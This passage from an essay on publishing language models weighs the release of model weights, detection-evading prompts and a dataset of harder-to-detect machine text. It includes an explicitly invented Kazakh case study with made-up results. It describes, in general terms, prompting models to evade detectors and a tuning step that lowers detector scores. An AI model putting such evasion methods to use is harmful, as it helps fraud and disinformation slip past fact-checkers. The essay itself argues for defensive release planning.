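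An application form stops people who would not bother to apply, but it may also exclude a small newsroom or a volunteer fact-checker. There seem to be no published data on how many applications the repositories reject or whether files have leaked. Restricted access has a poor record for model weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as proof that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. They say licence terms that limit how a model may be used are also hard to enforce, because malicious users can ignore them. Users of open weights can likewise switch off default watermarks. Because such licences and watermarks mainly affect honest users, they are weak reasons to release something a team would otherwise hold back.

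### A public release of 32,487 harder texts

When Wang and colleagues prompted models to avoid the features that made their text recognisable, both readers and most automatic detectors became less accurate. The researchers put all 32,487 new texts online, together with 17,017 original ones and the human judgements, and the paper includes the improved prompts.

There are good reasons to release the texts. Developers need difficult examples to improve their detectors, and few public collections have them in languages like Kazakh and Vietnamese. Wang and colleagues say that better multilingual detection could limit disinformation, particularly in languages with fewer resources. Releasing the texts also lets other researchers check the results. A fraudster has little direct use for thousands of student essays, news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs, and the models that generated them were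 already available.

On the other hand, someone could use the same collection to train a model whose writing is harder to recognise as machine-made, and the human judgements show which texts readers mistook for human writing. The prompts are easier to reuse than the texts, since they work on new subjects and require no technical skill. But they are plain requests that a determined user could work out alone, and practised readers still recognised several kinds of text produced with them as machine-written. The ethics statement covers consent, data licences and the value of detection, but does not discuss misuse of the improved texts.

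Releasing the texts seems justified, because they help defenders more than abusers. The case for releasing the prompts is less clear. Developers could train detectors on the texts without the prompts, so summarizing the prompts in the paper and sharing them in full on request would have kept most of the benefit, though it would have made the experiment harder to repeat. Retraining detectors on the new texts would give better evidence for or against release, by showing how much of their lost accuracy they regain.

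### Two objections to holding back

People who speak an under-served language lose the most when researchers withhold work on it. A speaker of Kazakh or Amharic may have no other tool that writes the language naturally, while one unpublished method makes little difference to an English speaker. Kapoor and colleagues list improvements in different languages and local processing of sensitive data among the benefits of open models. Better models can also help defenders, because statistical detectors depend on them.

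This is a strong argument, but the same speakers may also be the least protected against abuse, because they may have few fact-checkers and no commercial detector that lists their language. They stand to gain and lose the most, so a team should ask local newsrooms, teachers and fraud investigators what they would want before deciding how to publish.

The other objection is that withholding a model does little if similar models are already open. GPT-2 supports this, since students reproduced it within months. But the models have to be similar in the language in question. An open model that writes excellent English may write poor Kazakh, and only native readers can tell by comparing the models' text. The objection also weakens the case for releasing quickly. If people already have an open model that is nearly as good, they lose little by waiting two months for a better one while defenders prepare.

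### An invented case: more natural Kazakh

The team in this example and all its results are invented. Researchers at a university in Almaty fine-tune an open-weight model on 30,000 texts by Kazakh writers. They identify two plausible abusers, a gang that poses as banks in text messages and a foreign operator that runs fake local news pages.

In blind comparisons, native readers prefer the tuned model's text to that of the best open alternative in 70% of pairs, but have no preference between it and the best commercial service's. The tuned model would therefore give noticeably better Kazakh than before to an abuser who wants to avoid the commercial company's records, but no gain in fluency to one willing to use its service. The team then runs 1,000 texts of each kind through the detectors, each set to flag 1% of human texts of the same length.

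| Invented result | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Native readers' accuracy on single articles | 74% | 61% |
| Articles that the existing detector catches | 94% | 58% |
| Articles that the retrained detector catches | Not tested | 91% |
| 50-word comments that the retrained detector catches | Not tested | 66% |

Of 1,000 machine-written articles, the existing detector would miss 60 before tuning and 420 after it. Retraining the detector reduces the misses to 90, so the team can recover most of the lost performance on articles, but comments remain a problem. The team also has to check short human comments separately, because in Ozaman's tests, retraining on short machine texts made the detector wrongly flag far more of these comments as machine-written.

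One tuning step lowered detector scores without making native readers like the text more. The team dropped it and mentioned it in the paper only in general terms, because it helps people hide machine text without benefiting ordinary users.

The researchers decide to release the weights because the gain over existing tools is limited, most of the loss in detection can be recovered and Kazakh speakers would benefit. They first publish the paper and 5,000 labelled texts, including short ones, and give the retrained detector to Kazakh newsrooms and fact-checkers. Two months later they release the weights, with a watermark switched on in the accompanying software. They tell platforms not to use the detector to judge single comments. They also contact other groups that work on Kazakh, because a delay is pointless if one of them is about to release a similar model. OpenAI had trouble finding out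 about such plans in 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between laboratories.

If retraining had raised the detector only from 58% to 63%, and native readers had clearly preferred the new model to every commercial service, the team would have done better to offer the model as a hosted service with account records. It could have given the weights to a few vetted partners and reviewed the decision after six months. Schools without a reliable internet connection would have borne much of the burden.

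Public weights can't be recalled, so the team decides before release how it will respond to abuse. It names a contact to whom fact-checkers can send suspicious texts, and it budgets for retraining the detector twice a year. It also asks the sites that host the weights to report and remove versions modified for spam or fraud. If investigators link the model to a real campaign, the team will warn local newsrooms and hold back the next version until it has repeated the tests. Monitoring public forums would also take little effort, but it would mostly reveal amateurs, as it did with GPT-2.
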